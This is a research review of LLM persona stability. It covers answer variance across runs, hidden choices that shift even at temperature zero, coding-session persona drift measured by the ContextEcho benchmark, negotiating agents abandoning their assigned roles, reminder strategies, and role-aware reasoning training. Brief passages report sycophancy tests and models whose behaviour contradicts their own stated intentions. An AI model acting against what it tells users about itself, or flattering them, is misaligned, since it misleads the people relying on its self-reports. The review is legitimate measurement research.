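PERSIST changes the questions or their order between runs, whereas Suchecki and Florès (2026) kept the whole prompt the same in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They built 1,000 personas from the age, country, health, values and other details of real people in the European Social Survey. As each persona, GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions three times, for a total of 45,000 answers. Every question began a new conversation, and the model's temperature was fixed at 1. The questions covered attitudes to subjects such as immigration, religion and climate change, not personality traits.

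The researchers divided the variance into differences between personas and differences between calls for the same persona. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share that comes from differences between personas:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

It averaged 0.825, so 82.5% of the variance came from differences between personas and 17.5% from repeated calls. Two calls gave exactly the same answer 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed 57.9% of the time.

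The ICC depends on how much the personas differ as well as on how stable each one is. The table shows three of the 15 questions, with each variance given as a multiple of the variance in real people's answers to the same question.

| Question | Variance between calls | Total variance | ICC | Pairs of calls with the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in politics | 0.045 | 0.128 | 0.645 | 92.1% |
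| Need for loyalty to leaders | 0.263 | 1.204 | 0.781 | 73.6% |
| Personal responsibility for the climate | 0.038 | 0.716 | 0.947 | 62.2% |

Interest in politics had the lowest ICC of all 15 questions but the highest rate of identical answers. GPT-5-mini answered "Quite interested" for 88.6% of the personas, and such small differences between personas lower the ICC. The climate question had 11 possible answers instead of four, which made exact matches less likely even though the answers stayed close. For a developer with a single persona, the variance between calls is the most useful of these measures.

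Even at a temperature of 1, the persona's details explained 2.4 times as much variance in GPT-5-mini's answers as in the matched people's answers. Variance between calls was only 12% as large as the variance those details left unexplained in the people's answers, so a persona's stability can come partly from stereotyping.

*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), by contrast, reports that models' personality scores varied widely across repeated tests and were less stable than human scores. Changes to the input also strongly affected the scores. The results may differ because the GPT-5-mini experiment used detailed personas and unchanged prompts, and because the two studies used different models and questions.

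### Stable across runs but drifting within a conversation

*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had models play patients and complete a questionnaire about eating disorder symptoms. Across 50 runs, the standard deviation averaged only 2% to 4% of the mean score for five of the six models. The score was identical in all 50 runs for 30% of the combinations of question and test condition.

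The researchers then extended the conversation with nine exchanges on neutral subjects. Symptom scores rose over the conversation in four of five models. Repeating the questionnaire in new conversations would have made these personas look very stable, because it could not reveal a change that builds up within a conversation. There would also have been little random variation for a lower temperature to remove.

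The simulated patients' scores were also higher than the published scores for the cases they represented. The models were consistent from run to run, but they exaggerated how ill the patients were.

### A hidden choice that changes at temperature zero

A guessing game tests more directly whether greedy decoding prevents change. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told one model to secretly choose one of ten numbers or ten named items. A second model then asked yes-or-no questions to identify the choice.

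After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and used the copy to ask the first model which option it had chosen. They then continued the original conversation without that question, so the test could not affect the game. The table shows the average share of turns in which the reported choice changed.

| Model choosing the secret | Reasoning | Number game | Item game |
|---|---|---|---|
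| GPT-4o | Off | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | Off | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6 | On | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Off | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | On | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On | 71% | 33% |

In most of these set-ups, the choice changed at least once in every game. The models without reasoning used a temperature of zero, so random sampling of their replies can't explain the changes. The choice probably changed because the model never wrote it down, and so had to work out an answer from a longer conversation each time the researchers asked. Greedy decoding makes the answer repeatable for a given conversation, but the answer can still change after another question is added.

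Luo and colleagues say that reasoning often makes the problem worse. The choice changed clearly more often with reasoning in three of their six comparisons, clearly less often in two and about equally often in one. Some reasoning models, including Claude, didn't allow a temperature of zero, so not all the comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning. Many chat systems also delete earlier reasoning traces from the context. If that happened here, a model could have named its choice in its first trace and lost access to it by the next turn.

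Reasoning sometimes made the visible answers more consistent even when the hidden choice became less stable. In the number game, DeepSeek-V3.1's answers contradicted each other in 81% of games without reasoning and 29% with it, but its hidden choice changed more often with reasoning, which the conversation alone would not have shown.

Luo and colleagues reduced these changes by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a penalty for moving away from the probabilities it first gave to the ten numbers. The share of turns in which the model changed its choice fell from 37% to 14%, but it still changed its choice at least once in 95% of games. Its visible answers contradicted each other in every game, as they had before training.

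Luo and colleagues found that the choice shifted unless it was stated in the conversation. This limits what the game can show about personas, because a system prompt normally keeps a character's main features in the context. The result is more relevant to details the prompt leaves out. If a prompt describes a ship's captain as gruff but doesn't specify whether he fears storms, the model might give one answer early in a conversation and another later. Adding the first answer to the prompt would fix this more directly than lowering the temperature.

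### When questionnaire answers predict behaviour

A model can describe itself consistently without behaving as it describes. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found that the training that turns a base model into an assistant reduced variation in Big Five answers by 40%. They then tested whether the answers of 12 such assistants predicted their behavior. In a card game, for instance, the models decided how many cards to turn over when some carried penalties. In a test of sycophancy, the models answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion.

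Only about 24% of the relationships between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that studies of people would predict, compared with 50% by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance, with 82% of its relationships in the expected direction.

Assigning a persona also affected self-ratings and behaviour differently. A prompt describing an agreeable character strongly raised the models' self-rated agreeableness but had no detectable effect on sycophancy, which the researchers had expected it to change. A questionnaire alone would have suggested that the prompt worked.

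Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, that the Big Five was part of the problem. Broad traits predict specific actions only weakly even in people, so the researchers asked 11 models about particular behaviours, such as how carefully they intended to turn cards in the game that followed.

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, these answers predicted behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions do, with an average correlation of 0.40 across honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking. Big Five scores still predicted almost nothing. Of 88 correlations with behaviour, three were statistically significant, and two of those were in the opposite direction to the one expected.

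The results also varied greatly between models. The average correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku but −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose behaviour tended to contradict its stated intentions. On a test of implicit bias, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes showed more bias. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as support for their theory because people can show a similar pattern, but it means a user can't assume that a model will behave as it says it will.

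Part of the agreement within a conversation may come from the questionnaire itself, because the model's stated intention stays in the context and can influence its next action. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it. When they put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the relationship between answers and behaviour held for honesty and implicit bias but broke down for sycophancy. Sycophantic behaviour did not carry over from one conversation to another, so there was no stable tendency for a questionnaire to predict. Persona prompts made the self-descriptions more consistent across conversations but did not make behaviour match them.

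A questionnaire in the middle of a conversation can therefore change the persona it is meant to measure. Asking the questions in a copy of the conversation, as Luo and colleagues did, keeps the answers from affecting the rest of the conversation. Li and colleagues also used separate probes in their study of instruction drift. PERSIST usually left up to 70 earlier ratings in the context, so some of the measured variation may come from the test itself.

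The length of the answer matters too. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared the values that small open models expressed in short choices about everyday dilemmas with those in longer answers, where the models had to give 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of preference. The values inferred from short and long answers were only weakly correlated. Nair and Wang scored the two formats differently, which could explain some of the mismatch. But they scored all the long answers the same way, and the values in answers with five arguments also correlated only weakly with those in answers with 10 or 20.

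A model can also keep reporting a trait while expressing less of it in what it writes. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played characters described as having high, moderate or low levels of a trait. Between the sixth and eighteenth turns, the average self-rating of the high-level characters rose by only 0.20 points, while observers' ratings of them fell by 2.7 to 4 points, depending on how the prompt described the characters.

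## Persona drift over long coding sessions and conversations

Most experiments on persona drift use conversations of at most a few dozen turns. Coding agents, which read files, run commands and edit programs for a user, can work through thousands of steps in one session. Ding and colleagues built the ContextEcho benchmark to test whether a model's default assistant persona persists through such sessions. Volunteers gave them 57 real sessions, 32 from Anthropic's Claude Code and 25 from OpenAI's Codex CLI, with up to 2,484 user turns each.

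### Testing a copy of the session

Ding and colleagues ask each question in a copy of the conversation, as Luo and colleagues do in their guessing game. They make the copy at a chosen point and discard it after the reply. Before each question, they add a short request to set the coding task aside. The main results use five questions related to coding, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Another 20 cover identity, experience, preferences and the model's relationship with the user.

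Claude Sonnet 4.6 rates each reply from 0 to 3 without the preceding context. A reply that disclaims personal preferences scores 3, and one that simply names a favourite scores 0. The intended persona on this scale is therefore cautious and impersonal.

To separate the effect of coding work from the effect of a long context, the researchers also ask each question after filler, which is meaningless text with the same length and turn structure as the real session. The drift gap is the average difference between the two:

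Δ = mean over questions of (score after filler − score after the real session)

For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after real coding, a gap of 0.83. A positive gap means the model sounded less like an impersonal assistant in the real session.

The events of a particular session seem to matter little, since shuffled and unrelated sessions shifted the models' replies about as much as the original did. The models appear to respond to coding work in general, so part of what the benchmark counts as drift may be ordinary adaptation to the setting.

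As a control, the researchers asked 22 of the models five factual questions, such as the capital of France and the product of 7 and 8. The gap was zero for 21 models, and missing replies explain the small negative gap for DeepSeek V3. This suggests that real coding sessions don't lower scores on every kind of question, but the test is weak because an answer like "Paris" leaves no room for a personal tone.

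The identity questions are more informative. On questions such as "Are you a person?", the average gap for six models that drifted was 0.09, compared with 0.61 on the coding questions and 0.63 on questions such as "Are we friends?" The models still identified themselves as AI systems, but they became more likely to express preferences and feelings.

### Results for 23 models

For the main comparison, Ding and colleagues tested 23 models from 10 organizations at 12 points in one Claude Code session. The session had 9,643 agent steps, each a single message from the user or the assistant. Seventeen models had a gap of at least 0.30. The table shows nine of the 23 models, and because of rounding, some gaps differ by 0.01 from those calculated from the scores shown.

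| Model | Reasoning model | Score after filler | Score after real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 120B | Yes | 2.53 | 1.70 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 2.38 | 1.73 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 1.47 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 2.47 | 2.00 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
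| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | No | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Reasoning models were not consistently better or worse than the others. Their average gap was 0.51, compared with 0.35 for the others, but the gaps varied much more within each group than between the groups. The comparison is also between different models, so it can't show the effect of switching reasoning on or off in the same model.

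A model can show a small gap even if it does not keep to the impersonal persona. Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 0.88 after filler, so it was already expressing preferences freely and had less room to fall. This low starting point may partly explain its lack of drift, which Ding and colleagues call an important open question.

Opus 4.1 did change on another test, which required a single bash command with no introduction or formatting. Its compliance was 17.5 percentage points lower after real sessions than after filler, and its replies were typically seven to ten times as long. Haiku 4.5's compliance was 52.9 points lower. Models from other companies mostly kept to the format, although several wrote much longer replies. When the instructions specified the exact output, such as a single word or a fixed line of JSON, the coding session had no effect on Sonnet 4.6, the only model tested this way.

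Some early checks were misleading because they used only five replies per context. In one, Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.80 when scored by the usual judge and −0.20 when scored by GPT-5. With 125 replies per context, the gaps were 0.90 and 0.82. DeepSeek V3's gap changed from −1.00 under both judges to 0.44 and 0.54, although the second test also used a more reliable provider. In a small sample, run-to-run variation can therefore hide or reverse a systematic shift.

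### How early the change appears

Ding and colleagues looked more closely at the start of the session with four Anthropic models. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step. Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 by step 5, and Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.04 at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. Opus 4.1 showed no clear gap up to step 1,500.

In the full set of 57 sessions, tested mainly on Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was present by the first tenth of the session and shrank slightly afterwards. The model was given only a fixed-length window of each session, which by itself makes steady growth unlikely, so a further test used the whole preceding session. In that test, the gap changed by only 0.01 from start to end, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.18. This rules out much larger growth, but not growth the size of Sonnet 5's average gap of 0.165.

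These results fit better with a quick shift in manner that lasts as long as the coding work than with drift caused mainly by attention decay. After one step, attention decay can hardly have weakened the system prompt's influence much.

Such a shift would also explain why compaction doesn't reliably reset the persona. When a session gets too long, the software compacts it by replacing earlier messages with a summary. Across 169 compactions, the average gap changed by −0.03, within the ±0.08 range the researchers had chosen in advance as negligible. After a compaction, the agent returns to the same kind of work, and coding content in general seems to be enough to produce the shift.

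Compaction might still reset the persona briefly. In the main session, the researchers tested each model 100 steps after a compaction. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had both first shifted within 25 steps, so they could have shifted again before the test. The 0.08 margin is also about half of Sonnet 5's average gap, so a modest lasting reduction would have counted as no change.

### Different judges and another model's transcript

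The size of the gap depends on which model rates it. For Sonnet 5, five judge models gave average gaps between −0.116 and 0.166, with a combined estimate of 0.037. The judges agreed more on which models drift most, and all five found more drift in Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. In tests from September 2026 with the usual judge, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.16 and GPT-6 had 0.01, so newer models don't always drift less.

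A more serious limit is that most of the 23 models continued a transcript written by a Claude model. GPT-5, for example, received Claude's messages as if they were its own earlier turns. Its gap may therefore reflect how far it imitates Claude's direct manner, and its persona might change less, or more, in a session it wrote itself. The source of the transcript seems to matter, since Claude Code sessions produced about twice as large a gap as Codex sessions in the same model. But the sessions also came from different people and tasks, which could explain some of that difference.

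### What the anchor does

Ding and colleagues tried to reverse the shift by inserting an "anchor" of about 78 tokens between the session and the question. The anchor consists of two user messages, each followed by a scripted assistant reply. The first message reminds the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no continuity between sessions and no opinions about the user. The second asks for a bare bash command and gives an example. With the anchor in place, nearly all the models scored close to 3.

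To test whether the content mattered, the researchers replaced it with unrelated exchanges that had the same four-message structure. The table shows the results for Sonnet 5.

| Text inserted | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Exchange about note headings | 1.90 |
| Exchange about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Exchange about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions, both before the session and just before the question | 2.99 |

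The unrelated exchanges produced between a quarter and nearly half of the anchor's improvement. Interrupting briefly with a tidy, formal exchange is apparently enough to change the model's manner somewhat. The rest comes from the anchor's wording, which almost dictates the right answers. For example, a model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences will naturally decline to name a favourite language.

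The anchor also overcorrects some models. Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.47 after filler, 0.83 after the real coding session and 3.00 with the anchor. This is a success only if developers want the most impersonal replies possible. If they want the model's ordinary manner, the anchor moved it more than twice as far from that persona as the coding session did.

The persona content made almost no difference to how often Sonnet 5 followed output formats. The model met four strict formats 82.1% of the time without help, 90.2% with the anchor and 89.4% with the exchange about unit conversions.

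### Agents that take on each other's role

Unlike a coding session, a negotiation gives the model a second character to copy. In *ECHOING*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents negotiate hotel bookings, car sales and industrial supplies. One agent played a customer with a private budget and the other a seller, each with a system prompt that set out its role and goals. The researchers tested 22 customer set-ups, including the same models at several reasoning levels, against three sellers in more than 2,500 conversations.

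Shekkizhar and colleagues use "echoing" to describe an agent abandoning its role and taking on its partner's. In one conversation, a customer played by Gemini 2.5 Pro booked a room and then told the hotel, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" Depending on the type of negotiation, Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. The researchers measured echoing only in conversations that ended in a deal, which were about 93% of the total, so an evaluation that counted completed deals would not have detected the problem.

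GPT-4o labeled the conversations that contained echoing, and its labels matched those of human reviewers in 91% of 150 conversations. On another sample, it labeled 28% of conversations as echoing, while three other models labeled 38% to 46%. The published rates may therefore be too low.

Customers without reasoning echoed 37.7% of the time even at a temperature of 0.1. A token with a 60% chance against a single alternative at a temperature of 1 has a 98% chance at 0.1, so unlucky sampling by the customer can't explain most of these failures. A low temperature is therefore not enough to prevent echoing, but the researchers tested no other temperature for these customers, so the result doesn't show whether it helps at all.

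Reasoning reduced echoing only slightly. Reasoning models echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, and the rate was nearly the same at low, medium and high effort (32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9%). Comparisons within the same model also showed little benefit.

Shekkizhar and colleagues then read the reasoning traces of o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They report, without giving a count, that the models rarely checked their assigned role in these traces. The models focused on completing the task and often inferred their role from the conversation.

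A model can mention its role in its reasoning trace and still not keep to it. In one example, o3 called itself a customer agent in its trace but then wrote a supplier's proposal with prices and delivery terms. A useful check would have to compare the planned reply with the role.

A stricter output format reduced echoing more than extra reasoning did. When each agent had to fill in a field with its role before writing its message, echoing fell to 9%. The test covered only GPT and Claude models because Gemini models, which included the worst performers, could not combine this format with their tools. The 9% is therefore not directly comparable with the overall averages.

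Two other remedies did little or backfired. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed about as often when told in its prompt that it represented only the customer's interests. When the researchers added role reminders to the agents' own earlier messages, the agents began copying the reminders into their replies.

### When to repeat a persona, and what to repeat

The reminders failed, but different timing or wording might have worked. *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, from September 2026, tests both in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B played students with ADHD symptoms telling a friend about their school day. After every four turns, all four models rated the student's symptoms in those turns on a scale from 0 to 54.

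Some students received reminders on a fixed schedule. Others received them only when their score had moved more than about 4.3 points from their first score. Each reminder was a two-sentence instruction to remember the persona, the complete persona description, or new advice that another model wrote based on the recent conversation and a list of the symptoms that had become too weak or too strong.

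| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Complete persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Complete persona | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific advice | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The percentages apply only to the period after the second rating, when reminders could first take effect. Even with specific advice, scores fell by 7.7 points over the whole conversation. The estimated rate of decline after the second rating accounts for only about 1.6 of those points, so most of the loss came before the first reminder. Earlier reminders might have helped, but the study didn't test them.

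Waiting for drift before sending a reminder gave no clear advantage over sending reminders on a fixed schedule. With the same general reminders, waiting used a median of four or five, compared with three on the fixed schedule.

The reminders' effect was also brief. When reminders repeated the complete persona on a fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points between ratings with a reminder in between and fell by 5.2 points between ratings without one, although the second figure includes the initial decline. The software removed each reminder after one reply, but ContextEcho's anchor stayed in the context and still worked about 100 messages later. This suggests that reminders should remain in the conversation, though the two studies differ in too many ways to confirm this.

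The 87% figure should be treated with caution because the model that wrote the advice saw ratings on the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score. Its advice could have improved the score without making the character more convincing. The advice was also meant to restore the student's first score, so it would have preserved any mistake in the initial portrayal.

Some of the decline may not be drift. The judges saw only the latest four turns, and a student who has already described losing her homework has less reason to mention it again. Her symptom score would then fall even if her character had not changed.

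### Training a persona into the model

Developers can also train a model to speak as a particular person, so that the persona depends less on instructions in the context. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) did this with transcripts of appeal court hearings, school board meetings and council sessions. They then had the trained models simulate whole meetings and compared these models with ones given only a prompt describing each speaker.

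Merrill and Srivastava used one automatic classifier to test whether each simulated remark could pass as the real speaker's, and another to identify the speaker from among all the participants. They measured drift as the change in each success rate between the first and last tenth of a meeting. The table shows the size of that change, but not its direction, for models that also received labels such as "propose motion" with each remark.

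| Model | Remarks that passed, prompt only → trained | Change in pass rate, prompt only → trained | Change in speaker identification, prompt only → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.26 → 0.53 | 0.02 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.38 → 0.59 | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.36 → 0.61 | 0.07 → 0.09 | 0.12 → 0.08 |

Training made the speakers much more convincing, but it did not consistently make them steadier. After training, GPT-OSS-120B's pass rate changed more over a meeting, while speaker identification changed less. Many of the differences are no larger than the margins of error.

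Although the meetings were long, Merrill and Srivastava cut the conversation history to the most recent 1,024 tokens, so the models never processed the speakers' descriptions alongside hours of earlier discussion. The experiment tests whether a persona survives many turns, but it provides little evidence about very long contexts.

### Why some personas stay stable

Contrary to most of these results, *ANIMASK* (September 2026) reports that personas with explicit descriptions stayed stable over whole stories. Differences in the descriptions, tasks and measures could all contribute to the discrepancy.

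An explicit description gives the model a standard to follow. An ordinary coding session contains no instruction against having a favourite programming language, and scores in ContextEcho rose almost to the maximum once the anchor included one. But an explicit description can't be the whole explanation, because the negotiating customers and the students with ADHD also had their roles in the system prompt.

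How long a persona description influences a model may depend on the task. A story can renew a persona, because every scene showing a character's typical behaviour becomes context for the next. But the students' friend asked about lectures and homework without restating the students' symptoms, and the customers kept reading messages in a seller's voice. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training also pulls models towards service roles, which would make a customer harder to play than a hotel clerk. Customers did echo more often than sellers, but the researchers had chosen sellers that rarely echoed.

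The same model can echo more or less often depending on the task. When Shekkizhar and colleagues replaced the negotiations with a medical consultation, most models echoed much less or not at all, but Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 11.5% to 30%.

The studies set different standards for stability. A character in a story can change mood, learn something and speak less often while still fitting its description. The ADHD study counted any fall in visible symptoms as drift, and ContextEcho lowered a model's score for naming a favourite language. Whether a persona counts as stable can depend on the measure, as with the self-ratings and observer ratings in *Stable Personas*. A persona could therefore pass a broad test of consistency over a whole story but fail a test for particular behaviour every few turns.

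## Role-playing models that reason before they speak

Shekkizhar and colleagues found that negotiating agents rarely checked their assigned role while reasoning. Several research groups have tried to change this by training models to reason in character, which builds a reasoning-path constraint into the model. Their work built on evidence that ordinary reasoning can make role-play worse.

### Role-play scores with and without chain of thought

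In *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, Feng, Dou and Kong (2025) gave 17 models the same role-play tasks twice, once with a direct prompt and once with a prompt to reason step by step first. The models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4 Turbo. The table averages the paper's detailed results over all 17 models and weights each part of a benchmark equally.

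| Benchmark | Task and score | Average, direct → chain of thought | Models that scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroSS-MR | Pick the motive behind a character's action (% correct) | 52.5 → 42.8 | 16 of 17 |
| SocialBench | Questions on a character's knowledge, style and social preferences, and recall of earlier conversation (%) | 70.5 → 68.3 | 11 of 17 |
| HPD | Reply as Harry Potter (word overlap with a reference reply) | 14.2 → 13.4 | 10 of 17 |
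| CharacterEval | Reply as one of 77 characters in Chinese (rating by a trained model) | 2.53 → 2.52 | 10 of 17 |
| InCharacter | Answer a personality interview in character (match with the character's known personality) | 0.52 → 0.56 | 4 of 17 |
| RoleBench | Answer questions in a character's voice (word overlap with a reference reply) | 18.3 → 21.3 | 1 of 17 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that chain of thought tends to hurt on the first four benchmarks and help on the last two. Their count is right, but only on CroSS-MR and RoleBench did nearly every model's score change in the same direction. If reasoning made no difference, so that each score was equally likely to rise or fall, at least 10 of the 17 models would score lower about 31% of the time. The results for HPD and CharacterEval are therefore weak evidence of harm.

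Some of the changes are too large to be plausible effects on role-play. On SocialBench's English questions about a character's knowledge, chain of thought cut GPT-4 Turbo's score from 83% to 46% but raised Llama-3.3-70B's from 77% to 95%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 47% on the same questions, while a Llama model trained on R1's output scored 97%. Software that misreads some models' answers could produce this pattern, and ReasonBENCH showed how much scores can rise when answer extraction improves. Feng and colleagues don't describe checking for such errors.

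They also argue that models built to reason are unsuitable for role-play. This claim goes further than the paper's title, and the results only partly support it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored below the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B on CroSS-MR (50% against 62%) and CharacterEval (2.69 against 2.96), but the Llama model trained on R1's output averaged 89.5% on SocialBench, compared with 85.8% for Llama-3.3-70B.

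### Attention diversion and style drift

To find out why reasoning might hurt role-playing, Feng and colleagues examined 50 cases from each benchmark in which Qwen2.5-7B did worse with chain of thought. They propose two causes. In attention diversion, the model concentrates on reasoning through the task and neglects the role. In style drift, the formal, orderly language of reasoning replaces the character's way of speaking.

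*Thinking in Character* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of attention diversion. A user asks Cooper, a calculating astronaut who sees other people as sources of power, how he rose from an ordinary family. A model trained on ordinary reasoning traces planned a good answer to an interview question, with specific steps, lessons learned and perhaps "a motivational note to encourage the user". Its reply was a standard success story about hard work and perseverance.

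Feng and colleagues illustrate style drift with GPT-4 Turbo playing Jack Sparrow, the film pirate. Sparrow is told that his boat has been stolen. Without a chain of thought, the model replied that the boat was only "temporarily misplaced" and ended with "savvy?". It joked that he would steal the ship back when it reasoned first, but used none of his pirate vocabulary.

A formal trace doesn't always lead to a formal reply. In another of Tang and colleagues' examples, the character is a greedy, insulting bun shop owner. The model trained on ordinary traces planned its reply like an editor, with notes to open dismissively, belittle the customer and avoid being too wordy, but the reply was still rude and threatening.

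Neither cause has strong support yet. Feng and colleagues looked only at cases where reasoning had lowered the score, and they don't report how often each problem occurred. Style drift also can't explain the largest drop in the table, because CroSS-MR is multiple choice and doesn't require the model to write in a character's voice.

Reasoning may instead make a model worse at some judgements about other people's minds, whether or not it is playing a role. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same series on tests of such judgements. The reasoning models did better on one benchmark, ToMBench, but the ordinary models won every comparison on another, ToMATO.

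Style drift, as Feng and colleagues use the term, can appear in the first reply and need not grow, so it also differs from persona drift. Attention diversion could grow as a trace gets longer, but testing that requires traces of different lengths from the same model.

### Training a model to reason as the character

Tang and colleagues designed Role-Aware Reasoning (RAR) to address both problems. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model (the teacher) writes reasoning traces that follow set rules, and Llama-3-8B (the student) learns to imitate them.

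The first stage, Role Identity Activation, is meant to prevent attention diversion:

1. Take a conversation from RoleBench's training set, which has 137,920 samples based on 95 film and television characters.
2. Give the teacher the character's profile and a template written in the first person. It starts with "I am" and the character's name, then covers what the character feels, what their experience suggests, what they want and what they plan to say.
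3. Save the teacher's trace and reply.
4. Train the student to reproduce both from the original conversation, without the template.

The training loss is

L_RIA = −E[log π(y | x)]

where x is the original instruction, y is the teacher's trace and reply, and π is the student's probability for y. A token to which the student gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one at 0.9 adds only 0.11. Because x leaves out the template, the student has to learn to start from the character's identity without being told to. Its trace for the bun-shop owner begins "I am the Baozi Shop Owner".

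The second stage, Reasoning Style Optimization, is meant to prevent style drift. A character may need careful logic to analyse a problem but a more emotional inner voice to remember a lost friend. Tang and colleagues divided scenes into logical and vivid ones and had the teacher reason about each scene in two styles:

| Scene | Trace focused on facts | Trace focused on the character |
|---|---|---|
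| Logical analysis | Preferred | Rejected |
| Vivid interaction | Rejected | Preferred |

The student then learns to make the preferred output, y⁺, more likely than the rejected one, y⁻. The paper gives the loss as

L_RSO = −E[log σ(π(y⁺ | x) − π(y⁻ | x))]

where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Taken literally, this formula would give the model almost no training signal. If each token in a 300-token text has a probability of 0.5, the whole text has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰, so the difference between two such texts is practically zero whichever is more probable. Tang and colleagues presumably compared log-probabilities, as similar methods do. The loss is then 0.13 if the preferred text's log-probability is 2 higher than the other's and 2.13 if it is 2 lower, so training pushes the student towards the preferred style.

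The style prompts are also less distinct than the method suggests. The prompt for logical scenes lists "vivid and imaginative" as a possible style alongside "rigorous and logical".

### Where the improvement comes from

Tang and colleagues tested RAR on SocialBench and on CharacterBench, which uses a trained judge model to score replies on 13 measures. All the models in the table are versions of Llama-3-8B except CharacterGLM, a specialised role-playing model.

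| Model | CharacterBench average | SocialBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original dialogues | 3.19 | 57.2 |
| The same model, prompted to reason | 3.19 | 57.8 |
| Trained on ordinary reasoning traces | 3.57 | 61.1 |
| The same model, reasoning suppressed | 3.49 | 59.2 |
| The same model, reasoning extended | 3.05 | 61.5 |
| CharacterGLM | 3.21 | 60.0 |
| RAR | 3.69 | 65.4 |
| RAR without Reasoning Style Optimization | 3.60 | – |
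| RAR without Role Identity Activation | 3.49 | – |

On CharacterBench, RAR scored 0.50 higher than the model trained on the original dialogues, but a model trained on ordinary reasoning traces scored 0.38 higher. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning of the model trained on ordinary traces, so that it answered at once, it lost only about 0.08. The student therefore seems to have learned mainly from the teacher's better replies. Tang and colleagues did not test RAR with its reasoning suppressed, so its traces may contribute more or less than 0.08.

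Extending the reasoning had a much larger effect. Whenever the model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, the researchers replaced it with a phrase such as "wait". The score for staying consistent with the character's attributes fell from 4.14 to 2.58, and the score for remembering earlier turns fell from 3.81 to 2.59, although the SocialBench average rose slightly. These drops are the clearest sign in the study that a longer trace can weaken a persona, but forcing a model to continue probably exaggerates the problem, as it did when Roush and colleagues stopped models from ending their stories.

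RAR's advantage over ordinary traces on SocialBench comes entirely from three measures of how a character behaves in groups. One of them, for negative social preferences, rose from 45.5 to 68.5. The other six were unchanged on average, though understanding of situations fell from 43.8 to 35.2. RAR scored 52.9 for remembering long conversations, below the 62.5 of the model trained on the original dialogues. The model trained on ordinary traces scored 52.6, so the loss seems to come from training on reasoning traces in general. Poor recall of earlier turns could make a character less stable in a long conversation, even if single replies improve.

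Removing either part of RAR lowered the CharacterBench average, and Role Identity Activation mattered more. Without it, human-likeness fell from 2.78 to 2.30 and engagement from 2.93 to 2.22. Removing the style stage lowered some scores for consistent behaviour but slightly raised engagement. The style stage without Role Identity Activation did no better than ordinary reasoning traces.

In *Character-R1* (2026), some of the same researchers trained the model with rewards instead of imitation. Before it replies, the model has to find the relevant attributes in the character's profile, such as a worldview or a secret, and state them in its trace. The paper reports outperforming its baselines on most CharacterBench measures and attributes gains in memory and factual accuracy to this step.

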